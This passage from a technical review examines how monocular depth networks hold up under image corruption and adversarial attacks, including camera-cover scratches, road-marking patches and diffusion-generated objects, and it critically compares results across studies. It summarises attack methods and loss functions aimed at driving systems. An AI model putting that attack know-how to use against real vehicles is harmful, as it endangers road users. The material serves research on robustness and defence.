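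### Corruption benchmarks

The standard corruption test for depth networks comes from Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *RoboDepth*. They applied 18 kinds of damage to KITTI's test images at five levels of severity, which produced 62,730 images. The damage falls into three groups: weather and lighting, sensor failure and movement, and noise or compression from data processing. A second set applies 15 of the corruptions to indoor images from NYU Depth V2, leaving out fog, frost and snow. The benchmark combines two common measures into one depth estimation error,

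$$\mathrm{DEE}=\frac{\mathrm{AbsRel}-\delta_1+1}{2}$$

where $\delta_1$ is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. For each corruption, Kong and colleagues divide a network's total error over all severities by that of a baseline network. The mean of these ratios, in percent, is the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better.

Of the 42 networks they tested, transformers generally did better than convolutional networks. MonoViT, a self-supervised transformer, scored 79.3 outdoors, where lower is better and the baseline, Monodepth2, scored 100. Indoors, a version of DPT scored 83.2 against 100 for AdaBins. But the encoder and its pretraining also made a large difference indoors. Replacing the convolutional encoder of AdaBins with ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, raised its score to 134.7, a larger change than the gap between AdaBins and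 DPT. DepthFormer, a supervised network with a transformer encoder, scored 63.5 in a version labeled as pretrained on the ImageNet collection with about 22,000 categories, and 106.3, worse than AdaBins, in a version whose label differs only in naming the collection with 1,000. Chawla and colleagues provide better evidence that architecture matters, because their transformer version of Monodepth2 withstood natural corruption better than a convolutional version with the same training.

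Kong and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised networks are less sensitive than supervised ones to lighting changes and motion blur. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the training signal from that of the test conditions, because all 32 self-supervised networks were tested outdoors and all 10 supervised networks indoors, with different corruptions, severity levels and baselines. A different measure from the same benchmark suggests the opposite. Under weather and lighting changes, the supervised AdaBins kept 92.4% of its clean score and the self-supervised Monodepth2 kept 84.4%, though AdaBins was not tested on fog, frost or snow.

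The comparison of video with stereo training is better controlled, because it uses the same network. Monodepth2 scored 100 when trained on video, 117.7 on stereo pairs and 124.3 on both. The version trained on both did worst under noise and compression (136.3), and the stereo version did worst under sensor failure and movement (121.9). Kong and colleagues suggest that stereo training makes a network rely on consistency between the left and right views, which corruption could destroy. That explanation is doubtful, since the network receives only one image at test time. The pattern also doesn't hold for every network. Adding stereo pairs raised the score of CADepth, another self-supervised network, from 110.1 to 118.3, but lowered MonoViT's from 79.3 to 75.4. For the high-resolution Monodepth2, the results table has identical figures for video and combined training in every column, so one row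 is probably a copying error.

Resistance to one kind of corruption does not reliably carry over to another. When Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Monodepth2 on a single corruption, its error on that corruption often fell, but fine-tuning on severe weather or motion corruptions could make other results worse. There is even less reason to expect such training to help against a perturbation an attacker designs for the network.

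All 42 networks were trained on KITTI or NYU Depth V2, so the benchmark has little bearing on foundation models trained on large mixtures of data. *Enhancing Generalization of Depth Estimation Foundation Model via Weakly-Supervised Adaptation with Regularization* (2025) reports that these models also lose significant accuracy under corruption, sensor failure and bad weather. *OpenDepth* (2026) still uses the outdoor set from RoboDepth, combining it with real images taken at night and in fog and rain.

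### Changes to the scene itself

Nugent and colleagues changed the scene instead of the finished image. Their benchmark starts from 38 rendered scenes, each built around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. It applies 12 kinds of change, with up to 60 settings each, giving 13,693 variations. The table shows results on the main object for nine foundation models available in early 2025, averaged over the kinds of change. Instability is the variance of the error across versions of a scene. Lower is better in both columns.

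| Network | Average error (AbsRel) | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.24 | 0.30 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| MoGe | 1.46 | 0.31 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.69 | 0.29 |
| Metric3D V2 | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| Depth Anything | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| Marigold | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| MiDaS v3.1 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| ZoeDepth | 2.42 | 0.41 |

The more accurate networks were usually also more stable. Depth Pro had the lowest error for every kind of change, but when the camera rolled around its optical axis, it had the highest instability of the nine networks, at 0.50 compared with 0.32 for UniDepthV2. In one scene, it placed the middle of a fish's body nearest to the camera, although the head was nearer. Camera roll, changes of focal length, occlusion and unusual materials were among the hardest tests. Changes in lighting had little effect, even when they produced strong shadows.

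Nugent and colleagues write that an insufficiently robust model is vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but they did not run one. They report the mean and variance, which describe typical behaviour. Reporting the worst of the 60 settings for each scene would have amounted to a crude attack using the same images.

### Occlusion and lighting in VGGT

VGGT is a large transformer that predicts camera positions, depth maps and 3D points together from several photographs of a scene. Like Depth Anything, it uses DINOv2 as its encoder. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) tests how missing or misleading information affects VGGT. For pairs of rendered views, it measures the Sampson error, which is roughly how many pixels matching points lie from where the estimated camera geometry would place them. This tests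 the geometry between two views, not single-image depth.

In the occlusion test, Bratulić and colleagues covered randomly chosen parts of the object in one view with white squares. VGGT's Sampson error rose only slightly, while two methods that match points explicitly became much worse. About half of the attention heads (parallel units that perform self-attention) that had matched the points before they were covered still did so. The researchers conclude that VGGT fills in hidden parts using patterns learned in training. They consider this both a benefit and a risk, because the filled-in content may be wrong.

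The lighting tests used darker, brighter, coloured and overhead light. A result counted as a failure if the output was invalid or the Sampson error was above 10 pixels. VGGT remained accurate in most cases and handled even strong changes well when both views received the same light. It failed more often when only one view changed, especially under overhead light, which removes shadows, and under neon or rainbow colours.

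Another experiment in the same paper illustrates the difference between random and targeted interference, though inside the network instead of in the image. Switching off attention heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had almost no effect on VGGT. Switching off four heads in one middle layer, chosen because they matched points well, badly damaged the estimated geometry. An attacker who can only alter images cannot switch heads off directly, but may be able to find an input that disrupts them. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) presents a generator that produces coordinated noise for all the views. Unlike the white squares in the occlusion test, this noise is designed to corrupt VGGT's 3D points.

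### Scratches by chance and by design

A scratch on a camera can be ordinary wear or an attack. The SLASH attack by He and colleagues uses two straight scratches on the camera's front cover. The attacker controls only the angle of each scratch and its offset from the centre, four numbers in total. The same pattern has to work for a sequence of 3 to 20 frames. For comparison, the researchers sampled random scratches from the same range of angles and offsets.

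The table gives the results at night as percentages of the true distance to the target vehicle. A negative shift brings the vehicle closer.

| Network | Clean error | Shift from random scratches | Optimised to bring closer | Optimised to push farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −11.23 | −7.81 | −29.12 | +8.52 |
| md4all | +13.92 | −3.30 | −32.43 | +23.00 |
| DCPI-Depth | +2.87 | +6.20 | −8.84 | +35.90 |

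In all three networks, by day and by night, random scratches shifted the average prediction less than scratches optimised to move it in either direction. Part of the gap may arise because the random figure is a mean of signed shifts, so scratches with opposite effects offset each other. Much of it also comes simply from selecting the most effective scratch. Even the 20-trial search on Monodepth2, which only keeps the best of a single batch of candidates for each sequence, made vehicles appear closer by about three times the average effect of a random scratch.

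The scratches also worked on real cameras. He and colleagues engraved optimised patterns into acrylic and glass covers and filmed an approaching car through a scratched cover and a clean one at the same time. In the strongest case, md4all's prediction rose from about 20 m to 26 m. When they repeated the night recording with the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed md4all's prediction by only 0.1% on average, so a test drive without bright lights in the right place would not reveal the problem.

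### How the three victims were trained

The md4all network that He and colleagues attacked probably learned from video, although they describe it as supervised with metric depth labels. Their description makes training signal look like a possible cause of the differences between the networks. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (Gasperini, Morbitzer and colleagues, 2023) presents two versions of md4all: one based on AdaBins that learns from lidar, and one based on Monodepth2, with the same ResNet-18 encoder, that learns from video. He and colleagues write that the md4all they attacked shares Monodepth2's backbone, which fits only the video version. This version predicts depth in metres because its training uses the car's speed to fix the scale, which may explain the apparent mistake.

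DCPI-Depth is also self-supervised. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained it on video with a photometric loss and extra guidance from a pretrained network that tracks how pixels move between frames. For nuScenes, the driving dataset used in the scratch study, they built on Lite-Mono, a lightweight network that combines convolution with self-attention. All three victims are therefore self-supervised, yet their shifts ranged from −8.84% to −32.43%. DCPI-Depth differs from Monodepth2 in both its extra guidance and its architecture, so its small shift cannot be attributed to either one alone.

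The small shift does not show general resistance either, because DCPI-Depth moved least when the attacker wanted the vehicle closer but most when the attacker wanted it farther away. The gap between the two optimised results was 38 percentage points for Monodepth2, 45 for DCPI-Depth and 55 for md4all. The order was different by day, when the gap was 14 points for DCPI-Depth, 27 for md4all and 35 for Monodepth2.

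Gasperini and colleagues designed md4all to withstand night and rain. They trained a network on clear daytime images, then used an image generator to turn those images into night and rain scenes. They trained a second network on a mixture of the clear and generated images to reproduce the first network's predictions for the clear originals. On night images from nuScenes, the second network's average relative error was 0.192, compared with 0.283 for a Monodepth2 model trained on clear daytime images.

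In the scratch study, md4all was also the least affected by random scratches at night, yet optimised scratches moved its predictions closer by about a third of the true distance. This shift was slightly larger than Monodepth2's, but the difference is too small to count. Dividing by each network's average clean prediction instead of the true distance reverses their order, giving about −33% for Monodepth2 and −28% for md4all. In the farther direction, md4all's predictions moved more than twice as far as Monodepth2's on either measure. Training for difficult conditions improved md4all's accuracy at night but did not protect it from this attack.

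He and colleagues then fine-tuned md4all on images with randomly drawn scratches and optimised new scratches against the fine-tuned network. At night, the shift in the closer direction was −33.5%, compared with −32.4% before, and the shift in the farther direction fell only from 23.0% to 20.2%. They call this adversarial training, but the term usually means training on damage optimised against the network, so their experiment tests a weaker method. Training on random scratches gave little protection against optimised ones, which fits the distinction between average and worst-case damage.

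### Scratches optimised on another network

He and colleagues also tested the scratches optimised for each network on the other two networks, without optimising them further. The table shows the shifts at night. For each pair, they report the larger of the shifts from scratches meant to make the vehicle seem closer and those meant to make it seem farther away.

| Scratches optimised on | Effect on Monodepth2 | Effect on md4all | Effect on DCPI-Depth |
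|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −28.9% | −16.3% | +10.6% |
| md4all | −19.1% | −31.8% | +12.7% |
| DCPI-Depth | −16.0% | −23.7% | +35.6% |

The transferred scratches had roughly a third to three quarters of the effect of scratches optimised on the victim, and more effect than the average random scratch. Scratches from any source made Monodepth2 and md4all estimate that vehicles were closer, and made DCPI-Depth estimate that they were farther away, just as random scratches did on average. Some of the transfer may therefore be a general reaction to bright streaks, which a well-placed scratch amplifies. Scratches optimised on FCOS3D, a network that detects objects in 3D, shifted DCPI-Depth's estimates by 15.6%, more than scratches optimised on either of the other depth networks. An attacker without access to the victim could expect to cause a sizeable error but could not count on choosing its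 direction. All three depth networks learned from video, so the experiment does not show whether such scratches would also work on a lidar-trained network or a foundation model.

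## What happens when the same attack is run on all three kinds of network

In a single study, Liu, Wu and colleagues tested their road-marking attack on self-supervised, supervised and foundation-model networks. Vulnerability varied far more among networks of the same kind than between the averages for each kind. Which kind looks most vulnerable depends on how one classifies a single network, which they call "DPT".

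### Eight networks and one road patch

The attack used 100 street scenes from KITTI. The researchers pasted web pictures of cars, pedestrians and roadblocks into each scene, using 90 pictures to optimise the patch and 60 to test it. The obstacle stood about 12 m from the camera, roughly the stopping distance at 50 km/h. The patch began at the obstacle's lower edge, filled the width of the lane and covered about 4.5 m of road. The researchers had full access to each network and optimised the patch for a given scene, so only the obstacles were new in testing. The patches had almost no effect on other networks, so each score reflects an attack tailored to one network.

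The table gives the MRSR, the relative change in the obstacle's summed predicted depth. The last column shows the average share of the obstacle's pixels whose output rose by more than 14%.

| Network | Pedestrians | Cars | Roadblocks | Average | Pixels affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthHints | 1.319 | 0.941 | 1.108 | 1.123 | 0.944 |
| Monodepth2 | 2.431 | 1.868 | 3.157 | 2.485 | 0.976 |
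| ManyDepth | 0.977 | 0.583 | 1.211 | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| AdaBins | 2.151 | 1.008 | 2.334 | 1.831 | 0.999 |
| GLPN | 0.649 | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.398 | 0.839 |
| MiDaS | 0.329 | 0.240 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.833 |
| Depth Anything | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.973 |
| "DPT" | 5.589 | 3.562 | 4.314 | 4.488 | 0.999 |

If the outputs are proportional to depth, the patch increased an obstacle's estimated depth from 12 m to about 42 m for Monodepth2, 16 m for MiDaS and 66 m for "DPT". Even for MiDaS, the patch changed the depth estimate over most of the obstacle.

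DPT, Monodepth2 and AdaBins have the three highest scores for every type of obstacle. GLPN, MiDaS and Depth Anything always have the three lowest, though their order changes with the obstacle. GLPN is a supervised network trained on one dataset at a time, so a network can score low without training on a large mixture of data.

The paper has no error bars. Liu, Wu and colleagues say in the conference's checklist that they did not think statistical significance was important for these experiments. Another of their experiments, in which they optimised patches on one type of obstacle and tested them on all three, gives a rough idea of how much the scores depend on the set-up. On DepthHints, a patch made only for cars scored 0.657 on cars, compared with 0.941 for a patch made for all three types, although one would expect the specialised patch to do at least as well. Having fewer training pictures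 may have hurt the specialised patch, or the optimisation may have ended at a worse solution. Its score was 30% lower, a larger gap than the 18% difference between the averages of DepthHints and ManyDepth.

A patch optimised only for pedestrians raised GLPN's pedestrian score from 0.649 to 1.188, about the same as DepthHints under the same conditions (1.178). That patch scored only 0.057 on cars and −0.011 on roadblocks. GLPN's low average therefore partly reflects how hard it is to find one patch that works on every obstacle, and it would be less resistant to an attacker with a single type of target than the main results suggest. Specialised patches had little or no added effect on MiDaS and Depth Anything. MiDaS's scores stayed between 0.24 and 0.34 and Depth Anything's between 0.45 and 0.47, so their low averages are somewhat more convincing evidence of resistance than GLPN's.

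### The common dependence on the road

Liu, Wu and colleagues put the patch on the road because the gradients of the predicted depth had shown that all eight networks rely on the road. They rescaled each network's map of these gradients to between 0 and 1, so the maps show where each network is sensitive but not how sensitive it is compared with the others.

A direct test of patch position used only Monodepth2. The researchers compared the road patch with patches of similar size above the obstacle and to its right, where a billboard might stand:

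| Obstacle | Patch above | Patch to the right | Patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.272 | 0.214 | 2.431 |
| Car | 0.411 | 0.292 | 1.868 |
| Roadblock | 0.513 | 0.433 | 3.157 |

On Monodepth2, the road patch was 4.5 to 11 times as effective as patches placed elsewhere, which is good evidence that position matters for that network. For the other seven networks, the only evidence that the road matters more than other places is the gradient maps, because the researchers did not try patches elsewhere.

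Inserting obstacles up to 20 pixels higher in the image left a gap between obstacle and patch. As the gap grew, the attack weakened on MiDaS and Depth Anything but held up on GLPN. So all the networks depend on the road, but how far away a disturbance can affect the depth estimate seems to vary.

The dependence cannot come from the photometric loss alone, because it also appears in networks trained on depth targets. The researchers attribute it to the perspective and known width that lanes provide. That would apply to any network trained on driving scenes, but it would not explain why the same patch design changes one network's output fourteen times as much as another's.

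The physical test does not help with the comparison either, because Monodepth2 was the only model attacked. Liu, Wu and colleagues printed a road and a patch at a scale of about 1:50, placed a model car on the road and photographed it at several distances. They obtained an average MRSR of 1.088.

### Averages for the three kinds

The self-supervised networks DepthHints, Monodepth2 and ManyDepth have an average MRSR of 1.51. AdaBins and GLPN, the two networks supervised on a single dataset, average 1.11. MiDaS, Depth Anything and "DPT" average 1.77 if all three count as networks trained on large mixed data, but the average falls to 0.41 without "DPT".

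The table shows how the ranking changes when "DPT" moves to a different group. The fourth column gives the share of the variance in the networks' scores that the grouping accounts for. Any grouping accounts for some variance by chance, so the last column gives the average share if the same networks were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes.

| Treatment of "DPT" | Self-supervised | Supervised on one dataset | Large mixed data | Variance explained | Expected by chance |
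|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mixed data | 1.51 | 1.11 | 1.77 | 4% | 29% |
| Left out | 1.51 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 37% | 33% |
| Supervised on one dataset | 1.51 | 2.24 | 0.41 | 29% | 29% |

Networks trained on large mixed data are the most fragile kind in the first row and the least fragile in the other two. But grouping the networks by kind does not explain the scores noticeably better than a random grouping would in any row, so the average of 1.77 is not evidence that foundation models are worse, nor is the average of 0.41 firm evidence that they are better. The kinds may still differ in fragility, because a comparison of only seven or eight networks can detect only a very large difference.

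Liu, Wu and colleagues sort the networks by architecture instead. Their three convolutional networks and five transformers have the same average score, 1.51, although the transformers include both the highest and the lowest score.

### The identity of "DPT"

Liu, Wu and colleagues cite the DINOv2 paper for this network, although its name suggests the Dense Prediction Transformer (DPT) of 2021. The citation is probably deliberate, because they give it twice and cite the 2021 DPT paper separately for a point about convolutional networks losing resolution.

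*DINOv2* (2023) includes experiments that fit the label. They train a DPT decoder to predict depth on top of the frozen pretrained encoder, with KITTI and the indoor dataset NYU Depth among the benchmarks. A network of this type would pair a DINOv2 encoder with a depth decoder trained on measurements from a single dataset. Its depth training would place it with AdaBins and GLPN, as in the last row of the table, despite its large pretrained encoder.

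That reading is more likely but unconfirmed. Neither the paper nor the slides Liu, Wu and colleagues prepared for the conference name a checkpoint (the specific file of trained weights). They describe all eight networks as trained on KITTI or on a mixture of datasets, which is true of both candidates.

If the DINOv2 reading is correct, the DINOv2 network has the same basic design as the first Depth Anything, which *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) describes as a DINOv2 encoder with a DPT decoder. The type of architecture would then not explain the ninefold difference between their scores, 4.488 for DINOv2 and 0.497 for Depth Anything. Depth Anything was trained on tens of millions of pseudo-labelled images, with distorted inputs, whereas the DINOv2 experiments trained only a decoder on a much smaller dataset. Depth Anything's training may explain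 its lower score.

The attack settings differed, however. The attack on "DPT" had twice the limit on optimisation steps, which favours a higher score, but also twice the weight on the camouflage penalty, which on its face favours a lower one. The two networks may also differ in encoder size and output format, and a different format could change the score even if both networks were equally fragile.

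### Depth, inverse depth and the attacker's loss

Liu, Wu and colleagues write that all eight networks return relative depth. This is wrong for AdaBins and GLPN, which learn to predict depth in metres. The paper also does not describe any step for converting the disparity from MiDaS and the standard Depth Anything to depth.

There is no single standard procedure for rescaling depth predictions, so we cannot assume that they followed one. *Upsample Anything* (2025), a paper on enlarging feature maps, treats the scale and shift for inverting a DPT decoder's output as settings to be chosen. On KITTI, the usual choice depends on the kind of network. According to *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026), researchers normally rescale self-supervised predictions by the ratio of medians, but fit foundation models' predictions to the ground truth by least squares in disparity space.

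The omission leaves the direction of the error unclear as well as the units, because the road-marking attack increases the mean of whatever the network returns. If Depth Anything's output was disparity with no shift, a score of 0.497 would mean that an obstacle at 12 m appeared to be at 8 m, and a car would brake too early. If the researchers had inverted the output first, the same score would mean that the obstacle appeared to be at 18 m, and the car would brake too late. In the first case, the study would also be comparing attacks that push depth in opposite directions, and the scratches that He and colleagues optimised show that a network can resist attacks in one direction but not the other.

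Units also influence how strongly the camouflage requirement restrains the attack. The attacker minimises

$$L=L_a+\lambda\,(L_{ap}+\sigma L_{ma})$$

where $L_a$ is the negative of the obstacle's mean output, with extra weight on pixels that have moved little. $L_{ap}$ penalises a patch that does not look like a road marking, and $L_{ma}$ penalises any change in the predicted depth of the patched road. The product $\lambda\sigma$ is 1 for every network, so the attack loss and the road-depth penalty, which are both in the network's own units, stay in the same proportion. The appearance penalty is in fixed units. If a network returns metres, a 10% change in an obstacle at 12 m changes its mean output by 1.2. If it returns inverse metres, the same relative change is about 0.008. The appearance penalty then has about 140 times as much influence on the second network's patch as on the first one's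 at the same $\lambda$. A low score could therefore mean only that the attacker had to keep the patch looking more natural.

AdaBins and GLPN can be compared directly because both return depth in metres. Both learned from depth measurements, and the attacks on them used the same number of steps and the same penalty weights. The attack still shifted AdaBins's estimates 4.6 times as far as GLPN's, or 2.8 times as far with patches optimised only for pedestrians. Neither the training signal nor the amount of depth data explains that gap, which leaves architecture, pretraining and details of the training procedure as possible explanations.

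### Generated objects in real traffic scenes

In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the road-marking attack on five networks and compared it with a new attack. Their targets were vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and roadside objects already in 459 KITTI scenes, including parked cars and people beside the road, rather than obstacles pasted onto the road. They saved all test images as JPEGs.

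The new attack inserts ordinary-looking objects near the target. To choose where, it divides the image into candidate regions that do not overlap the target. In each region, it optimises a disturbance by gradient ascent and records how much the target's predicted depth rises. It then places the objects in the regions with the largest rise.

An image generator then fills these regions. It is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, and a vision-language model supplies a short description of a plausible object for each place. At every step, the attacker estimates the finished image $z$ and computes the gradient of

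$$L_{adv}=\lVert f_T(z)-2f_T(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where $x$ is the original image and $f_T$ is the network's output on the target. The gradient alone tends to produce unnatural textures. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore multiply it by the Jacobian of the generator's own update direction, the matrix of that direction's derivatives with respect to the unfinished image. In their account, this strengthens changes that correspond to realistic content and suppresses those that look like noise.

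Because of the factor of 2, the loss is lowest when the output doubles, which gives an MRSR of 1, and it rises if the output increases further. The road-marking attack instead maximizes the output without limit. Even if the new attack worked perfectly, it therefore could not be expected to reproduce the score of 2.485 that Liu, Wu and colleagues reported for Monodepth2.

The table includes the original road-marking scores for comparison. The last three rows show established methods for steering the image generator, which Chen, Wang and colleagues used with the same regions and object descriptions as their own method.

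| Attack | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | MonoDEVSNet | Depth Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road marking, original study | 2.485 | 1.123 | 0.924 | – | 0.497 |
| Road marking, repeated on 459 scenes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| One generated object | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Two generated objects | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Four generated objects | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
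| Four objects, steered with ADMM-Diff | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Four objects, steered with DPS | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Four objects, steered with MPGD | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The effect comes from the optimisation, not just from extra clutter in the scene. On Monodepth2, four objects generated without an attack gradient produced an MRSR of −0.04. Four optimised objects produced 0.12 in random places and 0.59 in the selected places.

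Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack consistently outperforms the road marking, which is true with two or more objects. With one object, the road marking did more damage on Monodepth2, DepthHints and MonoDEVSNet, while the generated object did more on ManyDepth and Depth Anything.

Depth Anything's resistance varies greatly with the attack. The road marking barely changes its depth estimates (0.04), which makes it look almost eight times as resistant as Monodepth2. One generated object has three times the effect of the road marking, and four have seven times the effect. With four objects, Depth Anything looks only twice as resistant as Monodepth2. Most of its apparent advantage in the repeated road-marking test therefore arises because the road marking is poorly suited to fooling it.

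The first object shifted Depth Anything by 0.12 and Monodepth2 by 0.17. The gap widened with each further object, which added only 0.05 or 0.06 on Depth Anything but 0.13 to 0.15 on Monodepth2. Perhaps only regions close to the target have much influence on Depth Anything. Liu, Wu and colleagues measured a weaker road-marking effect when they moved the obstacle away from the patch, which would fit this explanation, but neither study tests it.

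### An order that repeats

Four networks appear in both studies. In each, the road-marking attack changed Monodepth2's depth estimates most, followed by those of DepthHints, ManyDepth and Depth Anything. Four networks can be ranked in 24 ways, so the second study would match the first by chance about 4% of the time. Four generated objects also produced the same order. The three self-supervised networks ranked in this order under the vehicle patches of Cheng and colleagues as well.

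The scores in the second study are 5 to 12 times smaller than in the first. The more varied targets and the JPEG compression probably explain some of this difference, and a patch directly in front of an obstacle in the lane especially favours the attacker. The repeated attack may also differ from the original. Liu, Wu and colleagues link to a code repository in their paper, but Chen, Wang and colleagues write that the experimental details are not public. An MRSR from one study therefore cannot serve as a baseline for a network in another.

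The order also depends on how well the attack works on each network. When Chen, Wang and colleagues steered the generator with DPS or MPGD, DepthHints moved less than Depth Anything. With their own method, DepthHints' score rose from 0.07 or 0.11 to 0.46, well above Depth Anything's. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues had found that DepthHints looked resistant to patches until they searched properly for a good position. In every row of the table, though, Monodepth2 moved more than the other three networks common to both studies, and Depth Anything moved less than ManyDepth.

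A ranking may change again when an attack is tested on new scenes. He and colleagues optimised scratches to make vehicles look farther away at night. On the scenes used for optimisation, DCPI-Depth's estimates shifted slightly more than md4all's (35.3% against 31.2%), but on unseen scenes and vehicles, md4all's shifted more (28.2% against 22.2%). The road-marking study tests each patch on new obstacles, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues generate objects for a particular target in a single image, so their scores don't include any loss of effect when an attack has to generalise.

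Even a perfectly stable order would not show why Depth Anything scores lower. It differs from the other three networks in training signal, architecture, training data and pretraining, and any of these could be the cause. The repeated order among the three self-supervised networks shows that networks with the same kind of training signal and architecture can differ reproducibly in fragility.

MonoDEVSNet is a partial exception to the usual division because it learns from both exact depth in virtual scenes and reconstruction on real video. Its scores fall between those of DepthHints and Monodepth2 under the repeated road marking and under two or four objects steered with the new method. Adding depth targets to self-supervised training evidently does not guarantee a low score, though one network is not enough to determine what effect the targets had. The study includes no network supervised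 only on lidar, so it provides no evidence about purely supervised networks.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also leave the output format of Depth Anything unclear. They describe all five victims as trained on KITTI, which would fit a version fine-tuned to predict metres, but they do not specify one. If they used the standard version and left its output as disparity, their loss would have rewarded making the target appear at half its distance.

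### Transformers and small networks in a risk analysis

*AdvFMEA* (Anand Pandya, Siddalingaswamy and Singh, 2025) uses failure analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and ranks them by risk. It compares seven depth networks in the driving simulator CARLA and on KITTI, with physical attacks such as altered road markings in mind. Its risk score combines the persistence of an attack, the severity of the depth error and the attack's overall impact.

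They found that transformers suffer from systemic depth spoofing, while lightweight convolutional networks have higher rates of safety-critical errors. Both findings can be true. An attack might shift a transformer's predictions consistently but seldom far enough to be dangerous, while a small network that already makes larger errors could cross the danger threshold after a modest shift. The rate of dangerous errors measures the risk of using a network, which depends on both its ordinary accuracy and its response to an attack. The road-marking scores do not show a general weakness in transformers, because the predictions of GLPN and Depth Anything shifted less than those of all three self-supervised convolutional networks.

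## Training signal: learning from video or from lidar

The argument that self-supervision makes a depth network more fragile starts from the photometric loss, which is low for any depth that reproduces the colours and texture of a frame, even if the distance is wrong. The loss also constrains depth poorly where a surface has a uniform colour. An attacker could exploit these weaknesses by painting a misleading texture on a surface or by disturbing a region where the network never learned to estimate depth reliably. Both weaknesses follow from the loss formula, but the published attacks do not directly test whether they make trained networks easier to attack.

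### What the photometric loss rewards

Take a stereo pair, with cameras a distance $B$ apart and a focal length of $f$ pixels. A point at depth $D$ shifts sideways by $fB/D$ pixels between the two views. If $I_s$ is the second view, the colour that the loss looks up there changes with the predicted depth at the rate

$$\frac{\partial I_s}{\partial D}=\frac{\partial I_s}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{fB}{D^2}$$

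The first factor is the local contrast of the image. It is zero on an evenly coloured car door, so the loss gives no direction for correcting the depth, and only the smoothness term has any effect. The second factor falls with the square of the distance. KITTI's cameras are 0.54 m apart, and the focal length is about 600 pixels at an image width of 1,024 pixels. A depth error of 1 m therefore shifts the matching point by about 5 pixels for a car 7.5 m away but only 0.2 pixels for one 40 m away.

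Depth is ambiguous in uniform regions of a single pair of frames, but the trained network is not necessarily easy to mislead there. Its training data includes thousands of roads, many with markings, cracks or shadows that reveal the depth, and it can learn from these what depth a bare road should have.

The texture premise has a similar gap. The loss uses texture to check the network's finished depth map, but this does not reward the network for relying on texture to produce it.

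A direct test of the third premise would place the same patch on textured and uniform surfaces and compare the depth errors in two networks that differ only in training signal. The road-marking attack placed its patch on a fairly uniform surface and badly misled Monodepth2, but it also misled AdaBins, which learns from measured depth.

### Gaps and shortcuts in lidar training

Lidar can provide a depth target on a blank wall, but its labels are sparse. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined several consecutive scans to make the labels denser, but these still covered only about 30% of the pixels. Both training signals therefore leave much of the image unconstrained, reconstruction in areas of low contrast and lidar between the laser points.

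Supervised networks also learn shortcuts. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) printed a patch that was meant to look 150 m away. It had almost no effect on a lidar-trained network when it lay near the bottom of the picture, and it worked better near the top. They suggest that the network uses vertical position to estimate depth, since whatever appears near the bottom of a driving image is usually close, but their evidence is a handful of pictures. If they are right, the shortcut protected the network against this patch, although it might help an attacker who could change how high an object appears in the image.

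Hu and Okatani (2019) conclude in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* that their attack acts mostly through pixels the depth network hardly needs. They trained a second network to select the few pixels from which the depth network can still estimate depth accurately. The attack raised the depth network's root mean square error from 0.555 to 1.792. When they kept only the pixels selected from the clean images and blacked out the rest, the error was 0.706 on attacked images, close to the 0.683 on clean ones.

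That network learned from a depth camera, so this weakness does not require photometric training. But Hu and Okatani did not check whether the unneeded pixels lie in uniform regions. They also obtained their result with an attack that ignores the mask. When they optimised a single-step attack against the depth network and the mask network together, the error rose to 1.108, close to the 1.139 that a single-step attack caused with no mask.

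### The attacks of 2019 and 2020

Hu and Okatani knew of no earlier report of adversarial attacks on single-image depth networks. Three more papers followed in 2020, including *Monocular Depth Estimators* by Mathew, Patra and Mathew. The table gives the error against measured depth before and after an attack with full access to the network.

| Study | Training signal | Encoders | Dataset | Attack | Change in RMSE |
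|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Okatani | Depth camera | ResNet-50 | NYU Depth V2, indoor | 10 gradient steps, ε = 0.1 | 0.56 to 1.79 (3.2 times) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lidar | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 | KITTI | 20 gradient steps, ε = 16/255 | 4.2–4.7 to 25.3–42.3 (5.4 to 10.1 times) |
| Yamanaka and colleagues | Lidar; copying a stereo network | DenseNet-161; VGG-16 | KITTI | Patch | No error table |
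| Mathew and colleagues | Reconstruction | Six different networks | KITTI | Perturbation from a trained generator, limit 0.05 | 4.9–6.2 to 8.9–13.4 (1.7 to 2.7 times) |

Lidar-trained networks appear the most fragile in the table, contrary to the argument, but much of the difference may be because they faced a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues optimised each perturbation by gradient ascent on the depth error, whereas Mathew and colleagues trained a generator to flatten the network's internal features, which disrupts the depth map only indirectly.

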